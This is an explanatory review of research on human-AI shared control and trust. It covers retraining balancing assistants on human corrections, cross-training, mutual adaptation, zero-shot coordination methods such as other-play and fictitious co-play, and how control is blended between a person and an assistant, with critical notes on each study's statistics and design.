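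Four people worked with each type of assistant in each session. Participants did not know which type they had or that the last assistant was a retrained version, so the label "retrained" cannot have influenced their answers. They also changed types between sessions, so nobody judged an assistant retrained on their own corrections, and any preference for the retrained versions did not arise because those versions had learned the participant's personal habits.

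After answering the second session's questions on trust and performance, participants rated their preference between the two versions on a seven-point scale from "strongly prefer" one to "strongly prefer" the other. The published percentages combine strong, ordinary and slight preferences, so they do not show how strong the preferences were.

Participants balanced for only 90 seconds with each version before judging it, so their trust ratings are first impressions. A pilot who uses an assistant for months might rate it quite differently.

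### Retraining on disagreement episodes

The data for retraining came from the third task of the first session. At each disagreement, the software saved the vehicle's recent movement and the disputed action. SAC and DDPG then learned to copy what people had done at those moments. SAC-AIRL repeated inverse reinforcement learning on the new data, and the MLP and LSTM continued their ordinary training on it.

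DDPG had the most disagreements, with an average of 132 per trial, compared with 28 for each imitation-trained assistant. The averages are consistent with 12 trials per type of assistant, from four people doing three trials each. If so, DDPG had nearly 1,600 episodes to learn from, while each imitation-trained assistant had about 340. The imitation-trained assistants, which already behaved most like people, received the least new data.

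Mannan, Vimal and colleagues (2024) had already obtained mixed results with the method in a pilot study of nine people, *Embodying Human-Like Modes of Balance Control Through Human-In-the-Loop Dyadic Learning*. They reversed the direction of each disputed action in the training data and retrained the model on the changed version. A model trained on skilled people improved little when it balanced alone, and sometimes got worse. A model trained on people of all skill levels improved substantially, mainly by swinging less. Arrows displayed by the original skilled model helped participants, and arrows from the retrained version helped slightly more.

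One weakness of the method is that it assumes the person was right. In the main study, participants watched the disorienting dots while making corrections, and four of the five assistants never crashed when balancing alone. The participants' joystick movements did not move the vehicle, so they could not find out whether their corrections would have worked. Some disputes were probably harmless differences in style, but in others the assistant must have learned a disoriented person's mistake.

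The disputes may also have occurred at the wrong angles. In Mannan's solo trials, SAC, SAC-AIRL, DDPG and the MLP averaged between 4° and 10° from balance. If they steered equally well while participants watched, most disputes arose at tilts where no arrow ever appears. Retraining at small tilts can change what a neural network does at larger ones in ways that are hard to predict. A developer could get more useful data by starting the vehicle at 20° or 30° and using simulation to keep only the disputes in which the person's push led to a better position.

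Mannan tried six training settings for each assistant and kept the best version. For the imitation-trained assistants, this was the version with the smallest error in predicting a person's joystick movements in a recorded trial. For the reinforcement-learning assistants, it was the version with the highest average reward in five simulated runs. Neither criterion measures how well a version helps someone else balance.

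### What people did and reported

The table shows the disagreements from the first session and the results for both versions in the second. The trust scores are averages calculated from Mannan's breakdown of the answers, on a scale from 1 ("no trust at all") to 7 ("complete trust").

| Assistant | Disagreements per trial | Follow rate, original | Follow rate, retrained | Trust, original | Trust, retrained |
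|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 69 | 43.2% | 36.9% | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| SAC-AIRL | 59 | 44.4% | 56.4% | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| DDPG | 132 | 49.9% | 50.7% | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| MLP | 28 | 34.5% | 23.1% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| LSTM | 28 | 44.4% | 30.4% | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| All | 63 | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Average trust rose by only 0.3 points after retraining, yet 14 people preferred the retrained version, three preferred the original and three had no preference. People's views of how the arrows affected their balancing changed more clearly. Seven people said the original version made their performance worse, but only three said this of the retrained version. The number who said the assistant improved their performance barely changed, from ten to eleven. People may have preferred the retrained version because it hindered them less, even if they didn't trust it much more.

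People could also find an assistant helpful without trusting it highly. Three of the four who used the original DDPG in the second session said it improved their performance, but none reported high trust in it. They may have been wrong that it helped, since DDPG's arrows tended to make the vehicle swing faster. Retraining made this worse.

The follow rate dropped 7 points after retraining when the comparison includes the first session, but about 4 points within the second session alone. Before participants met a retrained assistant, their follow rate for original assistants had already fallen from 49.8% in the first session to 43.3% in the second, with declines for all five types. Participants may have relied on the arrows less as they gained experience, in which case the drop after retraining does not show that retraining made them less willing to follow.

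Averaging also hides large differences between types. After retraining, the follow rate dropped by 11 points for the MLP and 14 for the LSTM, but rose by 12 for SAC-AIRL. Each type had only four people, so one person could account for much of any change.

### Does retraining explain the preference?

Three people had no preference, and 14 of the other 17 chose the retrained version. If people were equally likely to choose either version, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.013 (sign test), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

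However, the sign test cannot separate the effect of retraining from the effect of order, because everyone used the retrained version second. If retraining made no difference and 70% of people preferred whichever version came last, at least 14 of 17 people would choose the retrained version about 20% of the time. An order effect of that size is plausible, since participants had just spent 90 seconds learning to use arrows from the same type of assistant.

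Mannan and colleagues did check whether practice had improved people's balancing. They gave each participant a score for each task:

*s* = (60 − average tilt)/60 + (1 − *C*/90) + (1 − *D*) + *A* + (*R*/*R*ₘₐₓ − *C*/*C*ₘₐₓ)

*C* is the number of crashes in the 90-second task, and *D* is the share of pushes that were destabilising. *A* is the share that were anticipatory, meaning the person pushed towards the lean to slow a vehicle that was already swinging back. *R* is the number of recoveries from beyond 20° to within 20°. The maximums are the highest counts in the data.

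Solo balancing scores did not differ significantly between the first and second sessions (*p* = 0.26), nor did solo and assisted scores within the second session (*p* = 0.37). Mannan and colleagues concluded that practice had not improved performance enough to explain the later results. In the dissertation, Mannan acknowledges that a larger sample might have revealed small learning effects.

Another difficulty is that the second comparison combines the effects of practice and help from the assistant. If it shows that practice made no difference, it also provides no evidence that the original assistants improved the score. Some types of assistant may have helped while others did harm, cancelling each other out, but 20 people are too few to tell.

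The score can also be higher for worse balancing. A perfect pilot who never moves from the balance point has no recoveries to count and scores 3. A pilot with an average tilt of 15°, no crashes, 20% destabilising pushes, 10% anticipatory pushes and the most recoveries in the data scores 3.65. A person who becomes steadier with practice could therefore get a lower score.

Even a perfect performance score would not settle the question of preference, because people can get used to the arrows and like them better without crashing less often. A tester could counterbalance the order and also give a separate group the original version twice, then ask which session they prefer. If 70% choose the second, the order effect is large, and the study's result is weak evidence about the effect of retraining.

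### Do people trust human-like assistants more?

Mannan and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive to an assistant with a more human-like strategy, even when that strategy is objectively worse. They also report that people trusted and preferred the reinforcement-learning assistants less. The trust ratings are consistent with this. In the second session, before retraining, one of the 12 people with reinforcement-learning assistants reported high trust, compared with four of the eight with imitation-trained ones.

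With so few people, this difference could still be chance. If the type of assistant made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.11 by Fisher's exact test. Results on the full seven-point scale were similar. Average trust was 3.3 for the reinforcement-learning assistants and 4.4 for the imitation-trained ones (*p* about 0.08 by a *t*-test). After retraining, the averages were 3.7 and 4.6 (*p* about 0.15). The gap of about one point is large enough to justify a bigger study, but the two comparisons come from the same 20 people, so they do not independently confirm each other.

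Conclusions about any single type are much weaker. If two of four people report high trust in the MLP, the usual 95% interval for the true share among all users is 7% to 93%.

The study provides no direct evidence that people prefer imitation-trained assistants. For the preference question, participants compared two versions of the same type of assistant, not different types such as an LSTM and a DDPG. Testing for a preference between types would require each person to try one of each and then choose.

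The disagreement counts are better evidence that the reinforcement-learning assistants steered in ways people would not have. All three had at least twice as many disagreements as the imitation-trained assistants. But DDPG's count had a standard deviation of 164 around an average of 132, so a few trials probably produced most of its disagreements. The difference between 132 and 28 is only about 2.2 times its standard error, even if we treat all 12 trials as independent. Each person contributed three of those trials, so the real uncertainty is larger.

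It is also unclear how much conflict these numbers represent. If each of the 200 samples per second counts as a separate episode, 132 episodes would be only about two-thirds of a second of disagreement in a 30-second trial.

The follow rates contradict the conclusion about receptiveness. Across all the tasks with arrows, people followed DDPG 53% of the time and SAC-AIRL 51%, but the MLP only 32%. This may be because DDPG tends to make long, continuous pushes. If its arrow points the same way for a whole second, someone who reacts slowly still has time to match it. An assistant that copies people's short corrections may change direction before the person's hand has moved. People might follow the human-like assistant less because its arrows are harder to follow, even if they trust it more. Hiding some of the arrows at random, and recording how long each visible one lasts, would help test this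 explanation.

### Correcting an assistant live

In the 2024 study, participants waited a week between correcting an assistant and trying a retrained one. Mannan and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing*, present a system that retrains the assistant while the person is still at the joystick. The person first balances alone and then with the assistant's arrows. Next, they swap roles:

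1. The assistant balances the vehicle alone.
2. It balances again while the person corrects it with the joystick, and the software records every disagreement about direction.
3. The software retrains the assistant on those disagreements, which takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary laptop.
4. The assistant balances once more, and the person decides whether to correct it again.

After each phase, the system plots the vehicle's speed against its tilt. A steady pilot produces small loops near the centre of the plot, while someone who keeps losing control produces wide ones. The person can therefore see how their own balancing and the assistant's have changed.

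Mannan and Krishnaswamy present the system as a demonstration and do not report trust ratings or results for a group of users. The system is useful for research mainly because it is fast. Within an hour, a person could correct an assistant and then compare three versions in random order: the original, one trained on their own corrections and one trained on another person's. This comparison could test whether people prefer an assistant that has learned from them personally, which the 2024 design could not show.

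Such a test would need to account for the fact that one round of live retraining may leave an imitation-trained assistant almost unchanged. For these assistants, the live system makes 20 passes through the data with a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) of 0.0000001. The 2024 study used 100 or 200 passes and learning rates 100 to 10,000 times higher.

People may report an improvement even when there is none, because they have just spent time correcting the assistant and expect it to have learned. To detect this, the tester could include some rounds in which the software waits 30 seconds and returns the assistant unchanged. If people prefer the returned assistant to the original as often in these rounds as they do after real retraining, their preference comes from having taught it, not from anything it learned.

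## Training a person and an assistant together

Retraining on disagreements, as Mannan and colleagues did, changes only the assistant. Training can also change the person, or prepare the assistant before it works with people. Three procedures come from robotics and game research. In role switching, the person and the robot practise each other's jobs. In mutual adaptation, the robot estimates during the task how willing the person is to change their plan, then either keeps to its own plan or adopts the person's. In training with simulated partners, the assistant practises beforehand with many computer-generated teammates.

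| | What it needs | What changes in the person | What changes in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role switching | Several practice rounds with each user, and jobs that both can do | They learn the robot's job and see what it expects of them | Its model of the user and its rewards |
| Mutual adaptation | A known best goal and a cost for disagreement | They may switch to the robot's goal | Its estimates of the user's goal and willingness to change |
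| Simulated partners | A simulator and a numerical reward, but few or no people | Nothing before they meet the assistant | Its whole way of controlling the task |

### Role switching

Human teams often train by having members take over each other's jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted this for a person and a robot. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action moves the task from one state to another with some probability and earns a reward. Training changes two parts of the model:

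- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the task moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the robot takes action *a*. Only the person's choices are uncertain, so *T* represents what the robot expects the person to do.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. It determines how the robot does its own job.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The designer sets starting values for *T* and *R*, and the software calculates the best action for the robot in each state.
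2. In the forward phase, the person and the robot do their normal jobs. The software updates *T* from what the person did.
3. In the rotation phase, they swap jobs. The robot chooses its actions at random according to *T*. Each time the person takes an action in the robot's job, the software adds a fixed amount, *r*, to the reward for that action.
4. The software recalculates the robot's best actions, and the two phases repeat.

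Suppose a person places screws and a robot drills them. The designer assumes that after placing one screw, the person is equally likely to place another or wait, and gives this assumption the weight of 10 observations. If the person places another screw in each of three rounds, the estimated probability rises to (5 + 3) / (10 + 3), or 62%. If the assumption had the weight of only two observations, the probability would rise to 80%. The robot will adapt slowly if the designer is too confident in the initial assumption.

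The rotation phase also shows the person how the robot's model predicts they will act, because the robot does their job that way. If it places the screws in an order they would never use, they know that its model of them is wrong.

Nikolaidis and Shah tested the method on this place-and-drill task with 36 people. Each person first described how they preferred to do the task, and the researchers started the robot with a plan that clearly conflicted with that preference. One group then trained by switching roles in a virtual environment. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial robot called Abbie. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

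| | Role switching | Giving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling actions that matched the person's plan | 96% | 75% |
| Real robot acted exactly as the person preferred | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| Trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Found the robot trustworthy | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| Time both were moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |

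The role-switching group moved at the same time as the robot for 71% longer than the other group did. Nikolaidis and Shah also report that the role-switching group spent 41% less time waiting, but their averages give a reduction of 29%. The 41% is how much longer the other group waited. Both timings come from only the 20 of 36 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. The researchers left out the others because a person's preferred order affects how long they wait.

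Trust was about one point higher after role switching, but the groups also differed in other ways. People who switched roles showed the robot the right action immediately, while people who gave rewards could only judge the actions it tried. The groups' robots also used different learning algorithms, and role switching took slightly longer. Most importantly, the role-switching group ended up with a robot that did what they wanted, and they may have trusted it for that reason rather than because they had done its job.

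Two more groups would help separate these explanations. People in one group would demonstrate the robot's job, but the robot would not take over their job. People in the other would work with a robot that someone with the same preferred order had already trained. If the second group trusted the robot as much as people who had switched roles with it, the match between the robot's behavior and the person's plan would be enough to explain the result.

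Like retraining on disagreements, role switching treats whatever the person does as correct. This makes sense when choosing the order of screws, since several orders work equally well, but not when a disoriented pilot pushes the controls the wrong way. The method probably works better when the person and the assistant handle different controls, at least if the person can see clearly. Someone who normally steers could handle the throttle for a few rounds and learn how slowly the engine responds.

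Nikolaidis and Shah point out that a robot tuned to one worker is unlikely to suit another, so two people who share a machine would each need their own model. The software could detect that a different person has taken over by measuring the uncertainty in its predictions of the person's next action. This uncertainty is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one of them is 90% likely. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, it was significantly lower after role switching than after giving rewards. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) discusses using a similar measure to detect human errors. A sudden rise could mean an error, a change of mind or a new user, so the software would have to ask which.

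### Mutual adaptation

Sometimes the robot has a better plan than the person. In Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues' (2017) *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two bottles. The robot used the joystick input to infer what the person wanted, but chose the arm's movements itself. A robot optimized only for the task would always go to the better bottle and ignore the joystick, and could lose the person's trust.

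The method relies on adaptability, *α*, the probability that a person who sees the robot pursuing a different goal will switch to that goal at the next step. The model assumes that *α* stays the same throughout the task and, in this experiment, that people respond only to the robot's latest move. This robot estimates a person's willingness to change, whereas Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot based its actions on an estimate of the person's trust.

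The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other. It loses 0.32 points for each step on which it appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's. Suppose the person wants the worse bottle, the robot knows *α*, and *n* steps remain. If the robot insists on the better bottle, it can expect to lose

0.32 × [1 + (1 − *α*) + (1 − *α*)² + … + (1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹],

because each term is the probability that the person still disagrees at that step. The better bottle is worth only 1 point more, so the robot should insist if the expected loss is below 1 and give way otherwise.

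| *α* | Expected loss, 10 steps left | Best choice | Expected loss, 3 steps left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | Give way | 0.96 | Insist |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | Give way | 0.74 | Insist |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | Insist | 0.56 | Insist |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | Insist | 0.42 | Insist |
| 1 | 0.32 | Insist | 0.32 | Insist |

This simplified calculation ignores any doubt the person has about where the robot is going, and the full method also gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The calculation shows one way the method can fail. With three steps left, the robot overrules even someone who will never agree, because the penalty has too little time to add up. Nikolaidis and colleagues found a similar failure in simulation. Some simulated people with an *α* of 0 began by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to the better bottle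 that it went there anyway.

In practice the robot has to estimate *α* from what the person does. If it starts by treating the five values in the table as equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. If it insists for one step and the person clearly refuses to switch, the estimate drops to 0.25, then to 0.17 after a second refusal. The robot can therefore test a person by insisting briefly, then give way if they resist.

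In the experiment, 51 people each chose one of two bottles, and the researchers made the other bottle the better goal for the robot. Each person worked with one of three robots for three trials, then rated two statements about trust on a five-point scale.

| Robot | What happened | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always went to the better bottle | The robot ignored the joystick | Significantly lower than with mutual adaptation (*p* = 0.010) |
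| Mutual adaptation: insisted or gave way | 9 of 16 people guided it to the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once | 3.94 on average |
| One-way adaptation: followed the person | 15 of 17 people kept to their original choice in every trial | Highest, but not significantly higher than with mutual adaptation |

More than half of the people in the mutual-adaptation group had changed their plan by the last trial, and trust stayed fairly high. But the groups were too small to show that mutual adaptation does not reduce trust. Judging by the spread of ratings in the mutual-adaptation group, a comparison of 16 people with 17 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 points, so it could easily have missed a loss of half a point.

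Some of the difference in trust between the adaptive groups and the fixed robot's group may come from surprise. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people in both adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not mention giving this warning to the fixed robot's group, who needed it most.

It is also unclear why people gave way. The two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and one was better only because the researchers had given it a higher reward. People may have followed the robot because that was easier than resisting it. If so, they would presumably have followed it to the worse bottle too, and an assistant that can persuade people of anything is much less safe than one that can persuade them only when it is right. A tester could repeat the experiment with a robot that is sometimes wrong about the goal, and compare how often people give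 way when it is right and when it is wrong.

The method would need to count refusals differently for fast steering. Suppose the software updates *α* ten times a second and the person takes 0.4 seconds to react. The software will count four refusals before the person can respond, and its estimate will drop from 0.5 to 0.08. It will then give way to someone who was about to agree. The software should wait at least one reaction time before it treats continued disagreement as a refusal.

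Disagreement would also have different consequences. Nikolaidis and colleagues explain that two partners carrying a table need no artificial penalty for disagreeing, because the table stops moving if they push in opposite directions. In an unstable vehicle that blends the pilot's and assistant's commands, opposite commands cancel out and the vehicle keeps falling. If an assistant tests whether a pilot will give way, it should do so near the balance point, where a brief conflict is harmless.

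### Conventions that exclude new partners

Both of these methods take up the user's time, and most reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can provide. In a study of a simulated lunar lander with split controls, Simmons and colleagues allowed each agent up to 2.5 million training steps, or about 14 hours of non-stop play. Developers therefore train assistants with simulated partners. The easiest partner to provide is a copy of the assistant, and training with one is called self-play.

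Self-play works well for chess, where the aim is to beat the other player, but in cooperative tasks it tends to produce private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Choosing the same lever earns them 1 point if it is one of the first nine and 0.9 if it is the tenth.

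A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point and score 1 every time. A second pair will do the same, but probably with a different lever. If a player from one pair plays with a player from the other, they have a one in nine chance of choosing the same lever, so they average 0.11 points. They would have done much better with the lever worth 0.9 points, which both could have identified without any agreement because it is the only one with that value.

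The same thing happens with movement. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. Some pairs learn to swerve left and others right, so robots from different pairs crash half the time. In an unstable vehicle, an assistant might learn to push hard past the balance point because its training partner always catches the vehicle on the other side. A person who doesn't know about this habit would only see the assistant keep overshooting.

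Hu and colleagues tested how well agents play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with partners they had not trained with. One type of agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners from separate training runs. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to tell its new partner to discard their first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play their second card.

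The proposed solution, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training. Conventions that depend on a particular colour then stop working, so the agents have to find strategies that don't rely on such conventions. This raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

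Other-play works only if the developer knows which features of the task are interchangeable. Left and right are interchangeable in the balancing task, so the developer could show one partner a mirror image of the vehicle. That would prevent a habit of always recovering to the left, but not a habit of always overshooting, because overshooting looks the same in a mirror image.

A person and an assistant who practise together can also develop private conventions. After a month, a pilot may know that two quick arrows mean "wait", and the assistant may depend on this pilot's unusually quick reactions. Their results would then be weak evidence of how the assistant would work with anyone else. A tester can check this by swapping assistants between trained users. If performance drops sharply, the training has taught each pair to work well together but has not produced an assistant that works well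 with other people.

### Fictitious co-play

Another way to prevent private conventions is to train with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version fictitious co-play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
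2. Freeze these partners so that they can no longer learn, and train a new agent to get the best score with all of them.

The separate training runs provide different conventions, and the saved copies provide different levels of skill. Freezing the partners means that only the new agent adapts. A partner that was still learning would adapt to the new agent too, and the two could develop a convention of their own.

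Strouse and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two cooks make and deliver as much soup as possible. With a partner that imitated people, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. When the researchers left the early and half-trained copies out of training, the average fell to 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, leaving them out lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. An assistant that has practised only with experts may therefore be of little use to a beginner, which would be a serious weakness in a device meant for disoriented pilots.

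Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. They scored significantly higher with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a group that learned together, or with a model of human players. They also preferred it to each of the others. They preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one trained in a group, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly. The researchers did not measure trust.

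The comparison with the human model is limited evidence against training with human data, because the model learned from only about 10 minutes of recorded play in each kitchen. A better model might have closed the gap. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced this use of Overcooked, had found that agents did better with people when their training included models of human behaviour. Strouse and colleagues themselves suggest combining human-like partners with a diverse pool.

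Fictitious co-play can fail when a person has a goal that none of the training partners pursued. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the training partners learn to make onion soup because that earns the most points. The agent has never trained with a partner that makes tomato soup, so when a person tries to make it, the agent spoils the soup. A pilot who likes to let the vehicle rock gently might have the same trouble with an assistant whose training partners all held it still.

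A pool of partners may also be too small for a harder task. *OvercookedV2* (2025) presents a version of the game in which self-play agents develop signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Neither fictitious co-play nor other-play solved the problem of working with unfamiliar partners, although the test of fictitious co-play used a fairly small pool. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) proposes generating new partners with a model trained on simulated players, then fine-tuning it on a limited amount of human data.

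### Partners with human limits

A half-trained agent's mistakes may differ from those people make. For example, it may react instantly but do something pointless. Simmons and colleagues try to get more realistic variety by giving fully trained partners the physical limits of people, and call them cognitively constrained partners.

Each partner sees the lander with a delay of about 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its commands take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After each command, it must wait about 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another. It also misses changes in speed or tilt that fall below a threshold, which the designers base on studies of human vision. The partners differ in their average delays and in how sharp their perception is.

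The partners first learn to fly alone under these limits. The developers then freeze 45 of them and let each control only the side thrusters, while a new agent learns to operate the main engine. The new agent therefore has to cope with a partner that corrects late, holds its buttons down longer and sometimes misses a slow drift.

To check how human the partners were, Simmons and colleagues compared their solo play with that of 20 people on 22 measures. Overall, the difference from people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for agents without limits, on a scale where two random halves of the human group differed by 1.19 on average. Three of the measures show where the limits helped and where they did not:

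| | People | Constrained partners | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average press of a side thruster | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Average press of the main engine | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time to start correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The constrained partners pressed the side thrusters for almost exactly as long as people did, but they started correcting a tilt in less than half the time. How long they held the main engine also varied much less from partner to partner than it did from person to person. An assistant trained with them may still expect people to react faster than they do. For the balancing task, where Mannan and colleagues assumed a reaction time of about 0.4 seconds, a developer should include slower partners. The developer should also include some partners that push the wrong way, because delays and weak perception alone don't reproduce disorientation.

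Simmons and colleagues then tested whether their agents worked well with unfamiliar simulated partners. They compared these agents with others trained by fictitious co-play, in a population of agents, or alongside a single partner that was also learning. When the agents moved from their own type of partner to the other three types, the average score of those trained with constrained partners rose from 203.4 to 266.6, while that of fictitious co-play agents fell from 280.1 to 232.6.

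The constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, and an agent that starts with the hardest partners will naturally improve when it meets easier ones. This result is therefore not clear evidence in favor of the constrained partners. When Simmons and colleagues used only partner types that neither agent had trained with, the new agents scored 4.0 points more than fictitious co-play agents and 4.5 points less than agents trained in a population. Neither difference was statistically significant. The new agents beat those trained alongside a single learning partner by 27.5 points, which fits the idea that such pairs develop private conventions.

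When all the agents played with new constrained partners, those that had trained with such partners scored 20.8 points more than fictitious co-play agents, though the uncertainty range was 0.1 to 43.7. Whether the method helps people therefore depends on whether people are more like the constrained partners than the other simulated ones. As of October 2026, Simmons and colleagues had not yet run the 100-person study that would test this.

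Frozen partners also don't keep learning, as people do. For this reason, Simmons and colleagues limit their claims to the first few games with a new partner. After an hour, a person may have learned to wait for the assistant, but an assistant trained only with frozen partners will have had no practice with anyone who changes in that way. A developer could partly address this by training the assistant with partners whose delays shorten during a session, or by using role switching once the assistant has started working with its user.

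### How often researchers measure trust

Research on people and machines that learn together has produced much more evidence about performance than about trust. Kumar and colleagues reviewed 77 studies published before January 2024, of which 32 (42%) reported better performance and 18 (23%) reported better trust. These counts include only favourable reports, so they do not show how many studies measured trust and found no improvement. The evidence is also thin, since 23 of the studies did not give the number of participants and 15 had fewer than ten.

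A favourable report may not show that training raised trust. Nikolaidis and Shah asked about trust only at the end of their experiment, as did Nikolaidis and colleagues, so neither study shows how an individual's trust changed. A tester should ask the same question about trust before training, after training with the assistant, and after a few trials with an assistant someone else trained. If trust rises only for the person's own assistant, the rise is probably due to the two adapting to each other, but if it rises equally for both assistants, the person may just have become more comfortable with assistants in general.

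The lander study could provide some of this evidence with little extra work. Participants will play 20 short games alone, 20 with each of four types of agent and 20 more alone. They will rank the agents and say whether they would rather play with an agent or alone. The questionnaire has no question about trust, but the agents have colour names, so the researchers could add one trust rating after each block of 20 games without changing anything else.

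## Choosing when, how and how strongly the assistant acts

After training an assistant, developers still have to decide when it acts, what form its cues take and how much authority it has over the controls. These choices can change people's trust considerably even when the underlying model stays the same.

### The blending formula

A system that blends commands usually calculates

output = *α* × assistant's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command.

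The weight *α* is the assistant's share of control, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the assistant does).

Suppose a joystick runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and the vehicle is falling to the left. The assistant pushes right at +0.8, while a disoriented pilot pushes left at −0.6. If *α*, the weight given to the assistant's command, is 0.25, the output is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.6), or −0.25, which makes the fall worse. At 0.5 the output is +0.10, probably too weak to help, and at 0.75 it is +0.45. The commands cancel out when *α* is about 0.43. The same push from the pilot can therefore move the vehicle left, right or hardly at all, depending on the value of *α*, which the pilot can't see.

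In Collier and colleagues' robot-arm study, the joystick set the arm's speed and the formula set only its direction. The researchers call the angle between the person's commanded direction and the arm's actual direction the disagreement angle. If the two commands are equally strong and at right angles, the disagreement angle is 18° when *α* is 0.25, 45° when *α* is 0.5 and 72° when *α* is 0.75. If the commands are 20° apart, it is 10° when *α* is 0.5. The angle tended to be larger when people felt less in control, so the researchers suggest that software could track it during a task as a rough indicator of that feeling.

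Some systems add the person's and the assistant's commands instead of averaging them. Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction*, used this method to steer a powered wheelchair that people pushed from behind. In the joystick example, addition gives +0.2, which the pilot could reverse by pushing all the way left. Addition keeps the person's command at full strength, which helps when the person is right but is dangerous when they are disoriented.

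### What changes as the assistant's share grows

Collier and colleagues set the robot's share of control at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After using each setting, people rated four statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." On all four, people reported feeling less in control as the robot's share grew, with the clearest differences in the middle of the range. The arm also took a shorter path to its target as the robot's share grew. Across all the ratings, a stronger feeling of control correlated with a longer path (0.52).

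The trade-off was not absolute, since people still felt more in control than not during some nearly straight movements at high shares. The robot also had an advantage because the researchers had programmed it with the correct target. An assistant that has to guess the target could reduce both performance and the feeling of control.

The same participants then set the share themselves with a dial. In 54% of trials their average setting was around 0.5, in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials they didn't move it after the trial began. The starting position may therefore explain much of the apparent preference for an even split. Starting the dial at a random value in each trial would test this.

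Farhadi and colleagues write that studies consistently find shared control preserves the feeling of control and raises satisfaction, compared with both manual and fully automated control. Collier and colleagues' results contradict the claim about felt control, at least in comparison with manual control. The claim about satisfaction has more support. In a wheelchair test reported in *CoNav Chair* (2025), 15 participants preferred shared control, six preferred manual control and none preferred full automation. Those who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to choose manual control, perhaps because they had less to gain from help.

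In haptic shared control of a car, a motor applies force to the steering wheel, and the driver can feel it and push back. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which haptic shared control reduced the hit rate from 21.2% to 15.2% when drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared haptic shared control with traded control. In traded control, the automation lets go completely when the driver turns the wheel with enough force, and begins to take back control after the driver has eased off for a second. The 24 participants overtook slower traffic in a driving simulator. Once in every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

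Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came less close to a collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may arise because George and colleagues counted the start of a steering conflict as the driver's response under shared control. A driver already pushing on the wheel could meet that definition before noticing anything wrong. The larger safety margin doesn't depend on this definition, so it is better evidence that shared control helped.

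More steering conflict was associated with a weaker feeling that the car understood the driver. Surprisingly, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, so feeling in control may be a poor guide to how ready someone is to step in. Feeling in control also differs from trust, since a passenger can trust a good driver while having no control. Collier and colleagues did not measure trust.

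### Letting the share change during the task

No fixed split of control suits every moment. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes setting *α*, the weight that divides control between user and robot, as usually the hard part of blending, because the right value depends on the task, the user's skill, intention and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty.

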